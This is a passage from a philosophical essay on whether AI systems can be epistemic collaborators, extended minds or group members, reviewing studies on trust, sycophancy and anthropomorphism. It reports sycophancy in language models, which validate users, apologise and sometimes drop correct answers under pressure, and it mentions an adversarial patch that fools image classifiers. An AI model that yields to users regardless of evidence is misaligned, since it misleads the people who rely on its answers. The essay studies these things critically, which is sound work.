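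But a collaborator has less need to testify than an authority does. In the argument, the system's point is that moisture can't be the whole explanation because the carefully dried batch failed too. The chemist dried that batch herself, so she doesn't have to take the system's word for anything, and the point would be just as good from any other source. If no machine can testify, the diagnosis no longer counts as expert opinion, but most of the argument still holds.

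### Trust that runs through people

When the chemist publishes, other scientists will depend on work they can't check. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that opaque AI systems disrupt how science handles this dependence.

Koskinen starts from the view, shared by many philosophers of science, that members of a large collaboration have to trust one another, and that trust is more than reliance. A climber who relies on a rope is disappointed if it breaks, but not betrayed, as scientists are when a colleague they trusted fakes data. Only someone who can take responsibility can be trusted in this sense. Scientists also have to trust each other's value judgments, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real effects.

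Instruments used to fit into this picture. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the designers who do. But many AI systems are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys called essentially opaque, meaning that no human *could* know everything relevant about how they reach their results. Koskinen gives the example of a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the image. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works. If a system's developers don't fully understand it either, the chain of trust doesn't lead to anyone who does.

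Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reply that scientists can justifiably rely on an opaque process if they have good evidence that it gives reliable results. This evidence can come from validation, robustness checks, the process's past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but says their account leaves out responsibility and treats trust as if it were reliance.

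A possible middle position is that scientists could trust the people who test an AI system instead of those who built it. Doctors have similarly prescribed drugs for decades without anyone knowing how they worked, because they trusted the people who ran the trials. The AI system's testers could be held responsible for the quality of their tests, but not for value judgments in the system that the tests didn't reveal. A company can also update a model between experiments, whereas a drug remains the same compound.

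Sparrow and Flenady raise a different danger, that institutions may hold people responsible for claims they never asserted. If the chemist's agent posts its diagnosis to a shared database overnight, her name may be on a claim she has never read.

Koskinen concedes that opacity does no harm if scientists use an opaque system only to come up with hypotheses, and justify those hypotheses without it. Human minds are opaque too. A chemist may not know why a mild oxidant occurred to her, and her colleagues don't care, because the case for it has to be public and needn't resemble the thinking that led to it. A computer-checked proof is the most extreme example, since its readers need not trust whoever found it. In OpenAI's chemistry project, the case for the mild oxidant was the measured yields. Koskinen's objection is therefore much more serious for an AI system that acts as an authority than for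 one whose suggestions people test by other means.

### "No internal locus"

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) deny in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models are epistemic agents. They divide human judgment into seven stages: grounding in perception, parsing of situations, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and values. They find that machines differ from humans at every stage.

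These differences rest on a claim about how the models work. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, given the text so far, then selects one and repeats the process. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, this procedure distinguishes continuations by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. They conclude that there is "no internal locus where claims can be tested, withdrawn, or defended". On their account, when the chemist's system appears to defend its diagnosis, it is generating further plausible text. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausibility takes the place of evaluation, and they say it persists even when the answers are accurate.

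If they are right, the participation view is in trouble, because it requires only that a participant contribute reasons and revise them under challenge. But the argument moves too quickly from the procedure to what it can achieve. "It picks likely words" doesn't explain how the model works out which words are likely. Keeping track of what follows from what helps a great deal in predicting the next line of a sound argument. One could also describe the chemist's brain as cells that fire when their inputs pass a threshold, and nobody would conclude that she can't separate truth from falsehood because no single cell can.

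The claim about metacognition is also too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack it entirely and must always produce an output. Marchal and colleagues cite studies that found early forms of it, along with a poor grasp of the limits of what the models know. A system that must produce an output can also output "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues answer that such statements are linguistic constructions, not signals of internal confidence. That may be true of some models, and researchers can test it by checking whether a model says "I don't know" more often on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If no result of such a test could count against the claim, then it is not a claim about what models do.

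It is also unclear why claims have to be tested *internally*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as continually tested against the world, other people and institutions. In OpenAI's project, reactions in an automated laboratory tested GPT-5.4's proposals. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that adding tools and databases makes a model "more convincing rather than more knowing", but a measured yield is also evidence of whether a proposal worked. However, the model and the laboratory together test the claims in that case, and in an ordinary conversation only the user challenges them.

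### How models respond when users disagree

Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 210 questions to 14 models and challenged every answer. The questions covered seven subjects, including health, law and religion. A third asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. The challenges followed templates. Depending on the question, a simulated user disputed the claim, its evidence or the model's competence, said that the claim contradicted established knowledge, denied that the model was qualified to advise, or warned that the advice could do harm. Each challenge had a mild, a medium and a strong version, ranging in one case from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false".

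This gave 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the replies, and on a sample of 320 its labels matched a human expert's 82% of the time. They matched 71% of the time on what had happened to the original claim, but two human experts agreed with each other no more often on that question.

| What the model did with its claim | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Kept it | 65.0% |
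| Softened it | 18.4% |
| Dropped it | 15.1% |
| Replaced it with another | 1.5% |

The models sounded far more accommodating than this. They validated the user, through praise, apology or agreement, in 85% of replies and openly pushed back in 2%. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology. Of these, 59% kept the original claim, compared with 68% of replies without an apology, so an apology was a very weak sign of whether the model had changed its position. Apologies were also more common in replies to strong challenges (42.4%) than to mild ones (22.5%).

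Most replies included some support for their claims. About 56% included reasoning and 12% named a source. On requests for advice, 28% of replies referred the user to an outside authority. The figure was 57% for health and 49% for law, compared with 6% for questions of fact across all subjects. Telling a patient to see a doctor may be exactly right, but it is also a way to avoid answering an objection.

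Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to give way to the user regardless of the evidence. Alnasser and colleagues review several earlier findings on it. Laban and colleagues (2024) found that models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "Are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by 17% on average. Sharma and colleagues (2024) traced sycophancy partly to training on human ratings, because raters are biased towards agreeable answers. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) reported that models are too confident in their first answers yet overreact to contradiction, so the same model can hold to an answer too firmly in one exchange and abandon one too easily in the next.

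In the 2026 study, the models dropped or replaced their claims in about 17% of replies. The other study's figure was 46%, but the two studies used different questions and measures, so the comparison doesn't establish that models have improved.

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. When a user flatly denied a fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became 23 percentage points more likely to keep its claim than it was on average, while the small DeepSeek model became 25 points less likely. The differences didn't follow size or general ability. The leading models varied widely, which suggests that much depends on how each developer trained its model. All of these systems generate text by predicting it, so prediction alone doesn't determine how a system behaves when challenged.

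### What behaviour under challenge can show

The chemist needs a collaborator that is answerable for its claims. The study by Alnasser and colleagues bears on whether models give reasons for their claims and defend them. It provides little evidence about whether they withdraw claims that fail, because the simulated users never gave a reason for objecting. They said an answer was baseless or false regardless of what it was. A separate check of the factual questions found that about 96% of the models' first answers were correct, so holding firm was nearly always the right response to those questions.

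A model could therefore do very well on the factual questions by never changing its answers, even if it didn't consider the objections at all. GPT-5.2's 0.8% might result from weighing the objections and finding them empty, or from keeping its answers just as firmly when they are wrong. Alnasser and colleagues don't present their results as a measure of quality, and they note that the right response depends on whether the answer was correct and what grounds the user had.

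A better test would use wrong answers as well as right ones, and sound objections as well as empty ones. A sycophantic model would drop wrong answers after sound objections, but it would also drop right answers after empty ones. A stubborn model would keep both. Only a model that responded to the quality of the objection would keep the right answers and drop the wrong ones. The testers could also vary the tone, since a sound objection should have as much effect when it is rude as when it is polite.

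If a system passed across many subjects, with objections it had never met in training, it would be hard to maintain that it had no way of testing claims. One could still doubt that the reasons it stated were the ones that led to its reply. The chemist could partly check this, as with the altered peak. Someone who accepts Smith's account of answerability would also require the reply to express the system's own evaluation of the reasons, and no record of its replies could prove that to a determined sceptic. The participation view doesn't require such proof. The chemist doesn't have it for her human colleagues either, although the fact that they are built like her gives her some evidence.

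A more practical problem is that a withdrawal may not last. The study didn't test this, because each exchange ended after four turns, with the model's reply to a single challenge. If a human colleague concedes on Monday that copper wasn't to blame, the chemist expects him to remember it on Tuesday, and she can complain if he puts copper back on the list without new evidence. An AI system with no memory of Monday's conversation may offer her the copper diagnosis again, with the same confidence and reasons. It dropped the claim when she refuted it, as a collaborator should, but she may have to refute it again in each new conversation.

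## The view that the human and the AI system know together

If an AI system forgets what the chemist refuted in an earlier conversation, she can keep a file of the points they have settled and give it to the system at the start of each new one. After a month, the file contains an explanation of why her reaction fails. She can't defend every entry without the system, because some depend on spectra she can't read, and the system can't continue the project without the file. Perhaps she and the system together know why the reaction fails, though neither knows it alone.

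Philosophers have developed three accounts that could explain how a chemist and an AI system know something together. The system might become part of the chemist's mind, it might combine with her to form a new hybrid agent, or the two might belong to a group that has its own beliefs.

### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out *whether* a shape fits. If a future player had a brain implant that turned shapes just as fast, we would call the implant's work part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no relevant difference between the implant and the button except their location.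 They conclude that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking were it inside the head. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the idea from thinking to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. He hears about an exhibition, looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga goes to the same exhibition but remembers the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, since he relies on his notebook as she relies on her memory. A twin whose brain exactly matches Otto's, but who has 51st Street written in his notebook, has a different belief and walks to a different place.

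Four features of the case support this verdict. Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook, he can easily get the information, he automatically endorses it when he finds it, and it is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial and are unsure about the fourth. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly it involves a belief. Someone who consults a guidebook once doesn't already believe what it says, and Clark and Chalmers expect the internet to lack several of these features for most people.

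The chemist's unit conversions are a good candidate for extended thinking. She could do them in her head, and if she always leaves them to the system and never checks, it does that work for her. So the most tool-like use of the system is also one of the easiest to count as part of her mind. The diagnosis is more like the guidebook. It is new to her, and although she accepts it at once, she didn't believe that copper was to blame until she read it. The file of settled points resembles Otto's notebook much more closely, but then the file, rather than the AI system, extends her mind, and she could have kept it on paper.

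### Extension and collaboration

In the argument, the chemist doesn't endorse the system's proposals automatically. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, generalize from this kind of case. They argue that people shouldn't automatically endorse the output of language models, which tend to be overconfident, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". They prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic endorsement.

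This conclusion is right about beliefs but goes too far when applied to thinking. Clark and Chalmers raise automatic endorsement only when discussing extended belief. For extended thinking, they ask for a two-way interaction in which both parts play an active role and performance drops if the outside part is removed. One of their examples is people brainstorming around a table. The chemist's argument could meet this standard even though she disputes every other line of it. But thinking together doesn't make the participants a single believer, since people can leave a brainstorming session with different opinions.

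Treating the chemist and the system as a single believer also removes one of the two parties that collaboration needs, leaving nobody else to be right when she is wrong. If the system is part of her mind, then she has in effect reminded herself when it brings up the carefully dried batch, and has only changed her mind when she rejects the strong oxidant.

Clark and Chalmers say that a person's beliefs might be "embodied in" a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator, provided there is enough trust, reliance and access. This is plausible when a chemist asks a colleague which supplier they used last year and writes down his answer, because he is serving as her memory. He is no longer doing so when he tells her that her mechanism makes no sense. The same colleague can do both in one morning, so the conflict is between two uses of a person or system, and neither use has to be permanent.

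Deferring to an authority fits extension better than collaboration. A user who let an AI authority's output replace her own reasons, as the pre-emption view recommends, would come close to Otto's automatic trust in his notebook. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects this view, arguing that the usual objections to pre-emption apply even more strongly to AI and that the user should treat its output as one reason among her others. *Doom Researching* (2026) reports a similarly cautious idea of Clark's, "extended cognitive hygiene", or taking care over which outside processes one lets into one's thinking. Even by that standard, automatically endorsing the output might be reasonable if the system had a good enough track record, but the user and the system would still not be arguing as colleagues.

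Some recent work treats extension and partnership as the same thing. In *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems*, Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues (2026) say that an AI system becomes a "cognitive partner" when it is reliably available, its output enters the user's reasoning without full verification, the user generally accepts that output unless there is reason to override it, and the user and system adapt to each other. They argue that asking whether the human or the AI had a thought then becomes as arbitrary as asking which region of the brain had it. But neurologists ask which region is responsible whenever a patient's memory fails. Similarly, if the hypothesis about the oxidant turns out to be wrong, the chemist will want to know whether the system misread a spectrum or she mislabelled a flask.

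Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, go further and describe AI as a component of individual cognition, beyond a partner or social agent. Yet they also want the human and the AI to constrain each other, which sounds like a relation between two parties. One way they suggest to measure the coupling is the mutual information between the two parties' decisions, meaning how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. If X stands for the chemist's verdicts and Y for the system's, it is

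I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about her verdicts and H(X|Y) is what remains once the system's are known. Suppose she judges whether each of a hundred reactions failed, and says yes half the time. H(X) is then one bit per reaction. If she copies the system every time, nothing remains uncertain, so the mutual information is also one bit, the highest possible value. It would be just as high if she always said the opposite. The measure therefore gives its top score to what Gutoreva and colleagues call "cognitive surrender", the unreflective handing over of judgment that they warn against. Their other suggestion, measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's, would expose copying, but it wouldn't show whether the chemist had a good reason to disagree.

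*Generative midtended cognition* (2024) argues that working with generative AI is closer to thinking with other people (social cognition) than to using a notebook, though not the same as either. It still counts the AI's interventions as part of the person's own creative process.

### Is coupling enough?

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. They joke that on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Clark replies that the pencil doesn't think, but neither does a single neuron, and the question is whether the pencil belongs to a larger system that does.

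This reply shows that a part needn't think, but not which things are parts. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that defenders of embedded cognition agree that people depend heavily on their surroundings but deny that any of those surroundings are literally parts of the mind. They can accept every fact about the chemist and her software and still deny that the software is part of her mind.

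Satisfying the parity principle can't be sufficient to make something part of the chemist's mind. Interpreting spectra would clearly count as thinking if it happened in her head, so the principle seems at first to help more with AI than with pencils. But it applies equally to a postdoc who interprets the spectra in the next room, and few people would conclude that the postdoc is part of *her* mind. Requirements such as constant use and automatic endorsement would exclude most postdocs, but they would also exclude the AI system in the argument.

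Anyone who claims that a mind is extended must also say whose mind it is. The usual answer is a human's, but *Extended Cognition and the Internet* proposes that a machine could be at the centre, with people extending it. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) tested a related idea with Digital Andy, a language model that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by retrieving passages from 58 of his publications. They concluded that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, although it looks rather like Otto and his notebook with a machine in Otto's place. In OpenAI's chemistry project, the model generated thousands of proposals and human chemists chose among them. We can't tell from this interaction alone whether the model extended the chemists' minds or the chemists extended the model.

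Some practical questions don't depend on whether the human and the AI system know together. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system people are actively reasoning with needs a justification proportionate to what is lost, even if the system only supports their thinking from outside. On either view, a company that withdraws the chemist's model halfway through her project damages her inquiry.

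### Hybrid expertise

Researchers who study distributed cognition start with a whole task and examine how people and equipment accomplish it, without assuming that one person is at the centre. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on a US Navy ship. Some sailors took bearings on landmarks, others passed on and recorded the figures, and another drew lines on a chart to find where they crossed. The whole team and its instruments together produced the ship's position.

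Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, apply this approach to AI. They argue that an AI system can't be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires a relation to understanding and intellectual abilities that such systems lack. But if a person successfully appropriates the system, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. They adapt this idea from the philosopher Michel Croce's account of the intellectual virtues of collective agents. On their view, other people should place their trust in the hybrid, and any duty to defer is a duty to defer to the hybrid.

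Paying for a subscription clearly isn't enough for appropriation, but a comparison of two students in *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* suggests what might be. One student writes dozens of prompts and revises the text extensively but accepts the system's framing of the problem and its evidence. The other uses the system only briefly but judges its suggestions by her own criteria, checks them against other sources and rejects those that fail. The second student has more epistemic agency because she has more authority over the problem, the evidence and the conclusion. By this standard, the chemist appropriates the system in the argument but not in the diagnosis, where she simply takes its word. The hybrid account and the extended mind therefore favour opposite habits, because checking and rejecting a system's claims helps to form a hybrid expert but prevents those claims from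 being extended beliefs.

The hybrid may be unnecessary. If appropriating the system gives the chemist an understanding of the reaction, then she is the expert and the system is an excellent tool that made her one. If she still doesn't understand the reaction, the system can't supply that understanding, since Ferrario and colleagues say it has none.

Defenders of this view could reply that an expert needs both understanding and a great many accurate judgments. Suppose a chemist understands how copper catalysts work but reads only 60% of spectra correctly, while an AI system reads 99% correctly without understanding them. Neither alone is an expert on failed copper reactions, but together they might be, if she can use her understanding to decide which spectra matter and what to do about the results. This is a reason to assess the pair as well as its members. A laboratory might sensibly certify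 a particular chemist with a particular system, and withdraw the certificate if either changed.

It is less clear that the human and the AI system together form an agent. *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, a commentary on the philosopher Richard Heersmink, reports his view that a distributed system without central control is not an agent, because it doesn't carry out anybody's intentions. On his view, a person and an artefact can form an agent when the artefact is transparent to its user and closely integrated into her thinking. The commentary replies that a person in full control of her equipment is only a simple special case, and that wider systems are just as genuine because their components interact in a coordinated way. This coordination shows that they are genuine systems, but not that they are agents, since the parts of a car engine are also coordinated and an engine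 has no intentions or beliefs.

If Heersmink is right, the chemist can be the centre of a hybrid agent as long as she directs the inquiry. But as the system sets more of the direction, it looks more like a collaborator, and the pair looks less like a hybrid agent.

### Groups with beliefs of their own

Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) offers a way to combine two parties without absorbing either into the other. They define an agent much as Köhler does for machines, by its representations, goals and capacity to act on them. An agent must also be reasonably consistent. A company or a court can meet these conditions if it has procedures for forming judgments, keeping to them and acting on them.

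Forming the judgments is harder than it sounds. Suppose the chemist, a human colleague and the AI system vote on why a batch failed. All three agree that water caused the failure if and only if both water got into the flask and the oxidant had run out.

| | Water got in | Oxidant ran out | Water did the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colleague | Yes | No | No |
| AI system | No | Yes | No |
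| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, majority voting or otherwise, can accept every consistent combination of individual opinions, treat the members equally, treat every proposition the same way and always give complete and consistent results.

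Groups therefore have to give something up. They might vote only on the premises and accept whatever conclusion follows. The group in the table would then hold that water did the damage, although two of its three members think otherwise. List and Pettit take group beliefs seriously because a group's view isn't always a summary of what its members think.

A pair has no majority when it disagrees. If the chemist's opinion always prevails, the pair believes exactly what she believes, and the group adds nothing. She and the system could instead divide the questions. She prepared the flask, so she decides whether water got in, and the system decides from the spectra whether the oxidant ran out. Each enters a verdict in the project file without seeing the other's. If both verdicts are yes, an automated laboratory adds oxidant and repeats the reaction with dry solvent. The laboratory would then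 act on the conclusion that water did the damage, although neither the chemist nor the system had drawn that conclusion.

This may be the best case for a joint belief, but it lasts only until the chemist opens the file and can draw the conclusion herself. She then depends on the system for one premise, as Hardwig's layman depends on an expert, and there's no longer any need to treat the group as a third knower. We would have more reason to attribute a belief to the group if the project were so large that nobody ever put all the verdicts together.

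Membership is also a difficulty, because the pair can be a group only if the system is an agent with judgments of its own. A cheap sensor could report whether the oxidant ran out, and nobody would say that it formed a group with the chemist. (List and Pettit allow that a group agent could arise without a shared intention among its members, so the pair may not need one.) Group agency allows the chemist and the system to disagree, which extension doesn't, but it can't establish that the system is more than a sensor.

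### Frameworks for human-AI partnership

Researchers in management and education have proposed frameworks built around the idea of partnership. These frameworks should be judged by whether calling something a partnership explains anything that a description of who did what does not.

Lin (2025), in *Cognitio Emergens*, distinguishes three modes. In the directed mode, the AI works as a tool within limits people set. In the contributory mode, it raises questions and suggests alternatives without being asked, but people keep the final say. In the partnership mode, the boundaries between human and AI "dissolve into a unified epistemic system" whose insights neither could have produced alone. Lin expects research teams to move between the modes, for example returning to the directed mode when the stakes are high.

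In Lin's example of partnership, an AI proposes a metaphor, a researcher refines it, the AI runs simulations, and the researcher interprets the results. This is a good description of collaboration, but the boundaries between the two haven't dissolved, because it is still clear who did each thing. Even if nobody could tell the contributions apart, that would only show that the records were poor, just as two songwriters may forget who thought of a line.

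Another of Lin's examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Lin writes that after it improved in 2020, researchers described engaging with an "epistemic partner", but Lin names none of them in the passage. AlphaFold changed how biologists work, as the microscope did, but a biologist who thinks a predicted shape is wrong can't give AlphaFold a reason and have it reconsider. By Lin's definitions, AlphaFold fits the directed mode better.

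The framework is more informative about what Lin calls epistemic alienation, in which researchers formally endorse a result that they can't fully explain or defend. Lin predicts that the risk is lowest in the directed mode and highest in partnership, and that alienated researchers will retreat to simpler ways of working. One could test this by asking researchers to defend their own papers without the AI. If Lin is right, we would learn something important about working with AI, but it wouldn't show that the human and the AI form a unified system, because people can also fail to understand what a separate colleague did.

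In *Generative AI User Experience*, Zhai (2026) gives three conditions for an epistemic partnership in education. The interaction must produce, transform or evaluate knowledge claims, with the AI contributing actively. It must divide roles, such as generator, critic or verifier, between the human and the AI. It must also have normative consequences, for instance for authorship and responsibility. Users then negotiate three implicit "contracts" over what to trust, who does the thinking and who answers for the result.

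Zhai says that a classroom system that Lee and colleagues described in 2023 clearly meets the conditions. Three or four trainee teachers learned about topics such as theories of learning with a talking speaker that took turns explaining material and answering questions. It drew on pre-programmed textbook knowledge, and the trainees tended to treat what it said as correct. If this is a partnership, the conditions don't require a partner to revise anything. A calculator in an exam nearly meets them too. It helps to produce solutions, it calculates while the student checks, and there are rules about using it. Only the phrase "active contributor" clearly excludes it, and a theory of partnership ought to explain what makes something an active contributor.

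However, Zhai is mainly trying to explain users' experience, and the framework is more useful for that. Students often say they like these systems but don't trust them. Zhai suggests that these attitudes are compatible because users keep adjusting how much they rely on a system as they find out where it goes wrong. If Zhai is right, trust should change after particular errors and differ from task to task. This claim is about how people treat AI, so it could be true even if none of the systems were partners.

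Woodruff and Hewitt's *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more restrictive view. Following the psychologist Keith Stanovich, they distinguish automatic and algorithmic abilities, such as recognising patterns, from reflective control over one's own thinking. In their view, language models have automatic and algorithmic abilities, but only humans have reflective control. They propose that designers build a "Knowledge-Building Partner", which supports inquiry without claiming epistemic authority.

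This at least tells a designer what to do. The system might offer the chemist three hypotheses and the evidence that would separate them, and leave the verdict to her. But the result isn't a joint knower, since only one of the partners can know anything. The argument for the restriction is also partly empirical. Woodruff and Hewitt say that the outputs of language models lack "resistance to revision". The models that Alnasser and colleagues challenged usually held on to their claims under pressure, but the study doesn't establish whether they did so for good reasons, which "resistance to revision" may also require. Woodruff and Hewitt may be right about present systems, but the fact that machines have so far been bad at reflection doesn't make it a distinctly human function.

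### Conclusions without reasons

The human in a joint knower might also accept a conclusion without grasping the reasons for it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that knowledge in the full sense requires reflective justification, meaning access to good reasons for what one believes. Language models can transmit reliable information but lack such justification. If people settle for reliable answers, Hila argues, they will have less reason to understand anything, and their beliefs will be less justified overall.

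Defenders of the extended mind can point out that ordinary memory has the same problem. Inga may not remember where she learned the museum's address, and Otto wrote it in his notebook without noting who told him. People still know many things after forgetting the evidence for them, and it would be odd to demand more from a chemist with an AI system than from Inga.

But the chemist never had the evidence for her belief, whereas Inga presumably once did. The chemist might reply that the system has the reasons and can produce them whenever she asks, just as Otto can look up the address in his notebook. But Otto understands the address as soon as he reads it. The chemist can't follow forty pages of peak assignments, so having access to them doesn't enable her to see that they are good reasons.

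The chemist can still be rational in another way. Hila says that people who can't evaluate a claim directly should consistently evaluate the reliability of its source, and the chemist can do this using the system's track record. But she then believes the diagnosis as an individual relying on a source, so no joint knower is needed. For the pair to know more than she does, the system would have to hold the missing reasons *as reasons*, and defenders of the instrument and participation views disagree about whether it can.

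### One party takes the blame

If the chemist and the system publish a false mechanism, only the chemist can lose her grant, and anything else the pair could lose also belongs to her. A company, by contrast, can be a group agent that others hold responsible, because it can pay damages, dismiss its managers and change its rules.

This is a problem for the claim that other scientists should trust the hybrid. It doesn't refute joint knowledge, because knowing something doesn't require being liable for it; a four-year-old, for example, can know where the biscuits are. Koskinen, who thinks that trust requires someone who can take responsibility, describes one possible solution, in which a human and an AI application form an extended agent and the human takes responsibility. Other scientists would then have somebody to trust, but the human would be answering for work that they may be unable to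 check.

*AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that humans must keep the final authority to evaluate results, however capable the system becomes, because accountability can't pass to a system that is unable to hold it. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The director of a hospital laboratory is accountable for thousands of test results that she never evaluates, and patients would be worse off if she overruled the ones that surprised her. She is responsible for choosing good methods, auditing them and acting when they fail. The chemist could be accountable for the hybrid's results in the same way.

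Forming a hybrid can also change what it is fair to blame her for. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, argue that AI extenders can expand what a person can do as an agent, but can also undermine her autonomy and reduce her responsibility. If the system catches errors that she used to miss, she has less excuse for letting one through. If it has gradually steered her towards its own view of the reaction without her noticing, it may be unfair to blame her alone. Some of the blame would then be left over, because the pair still includes no one else who could take it.

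## What leads users to treat an AI system as a partner

The chemist may start to treat her AI system as a partner without asking whether it has intentions or a share in her knowledge. She might do so because of what the system can do, or because of how its makers present it and how it talks. If people treated systems as partners only when the systems argued well, her treating this one as a partner would be some evidence that it deserves the role. But if a friendly voice and a cartoon face have the same effect, a company can get people to treat a system as a partner without making it any better at inquiry.

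### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the effect of presentation alone. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or no video. The videos drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining what a complex thing does, which he calls stances. Each could explain why the chemist's system suggested a weak oxidant:

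- **The physical stance** looks for causes. The chemist's words set off a long calculation, which made "weak oxidant" a likely continuation.
- **The design stance** looks at what the thing is for. Developers built the system to give useful answers, and a useful answer here names something that won't attack the solvent.
- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as an agent with beliefs and goals. The system thinks a strong oxidant would ruin the solvent, and it wants the reaction to work.

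The machine video used the physical stance and explained how a language model predicts the next word. The tool video used the design stance and gave advice, such as asking for the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of just asking about Paris. The companion video used the intentional stance and described language models as potential social partners. It also showed the model as a robot figure, while the other two showed a box. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, and the same account of how models learn from data.

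Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired. A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups, which Chen and colleagues informally call cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Capacities | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three groups |
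|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. That is a modest effect, but the video lasted less than five minutes. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not reliably change the ratings. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings.

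A companion differs from a collaborator, however, because someone who never disagrees can still provide the company and emotional support people want from a companion. Chen et al. had no video that presented language models as colleagues. Viewers of their companion video rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.31 out of 7, lower than the 4.77 among viewers of the tool video.

The ratings also bear on the dispute about shared intention. Having intentions and holding beliefs fell into the emotional group, along with free will, having thoughts and being self-aware. In a second study, those five capacities averaged about 2.2 out of 7, while reasoning, knowing, remembering, computing and having intelligence averaged about 5.2. The typical participant seems to have thought that a language model reasons quite well but hardly intends or believes anything. Somebody with that opinion could treat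 a system as a participant in her inquiry but would doubt that it shared her aim. (The opinion of people without special knowledge doesn't settle whether it does.)

### Beliefs about a system and reliance on it

The second study, in August 2025, had 604 new participants and also measured behavior. After watching the videos, participants answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictitious language model. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that divers can explore the ruins and then that the authorities have banned all diving there.

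The companion video again raised participants' ratings of language models' mental capacities, but it had no reliable effect on how much they relied on Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 76% after no video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video.

Participants agreed with 85% of Theta's consistent responses and 62% of its self-contradictory ones. The drop was larger among those who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%. If that result holds up, a chemist who thinks of her system as a word-predicting machine may be quicker to notice when its argument contradicts itself. She would then be better at challenging the system, which is part of collaboration, but less inclined to call their work collaboration.

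There is weaker evidence that performance affects what people believe about a system. Some participants rated the models' capacities only after working with Theta. Among viewers of the companion video, these participants gave lower cognitive ratings than those who hadn't worked with it (5.41 versus 5.83). The same was true among viewers of the tool video (4.79 versus 5.33). The difference was not reliable when Chen and colleagues combined everyone who had watched a video, though it would make sense for people to think less of a system that keeps contradicting itself.

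Cognitive ratings also fell between the two studies, from 5.58 to 5.22 on the capacities both included, although language models improved over those nine months. If people's attributions depended only on what the best systems could do, the ratings should have risen. The comparison is loose, though, because the first study screened people by their self-reported knowledge of AI and asked about 40 capacities, while the second screened them by how often they used it and asked about ten.

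Both studies measured the immediate effect of a single message, and the second used trivia questions whose answers had no consequences. A chemist hears conflicting messages about AI for years from advertisements, colleagues and newspapers, and nobody knows which of them have the most influence.

### One agent in three positions

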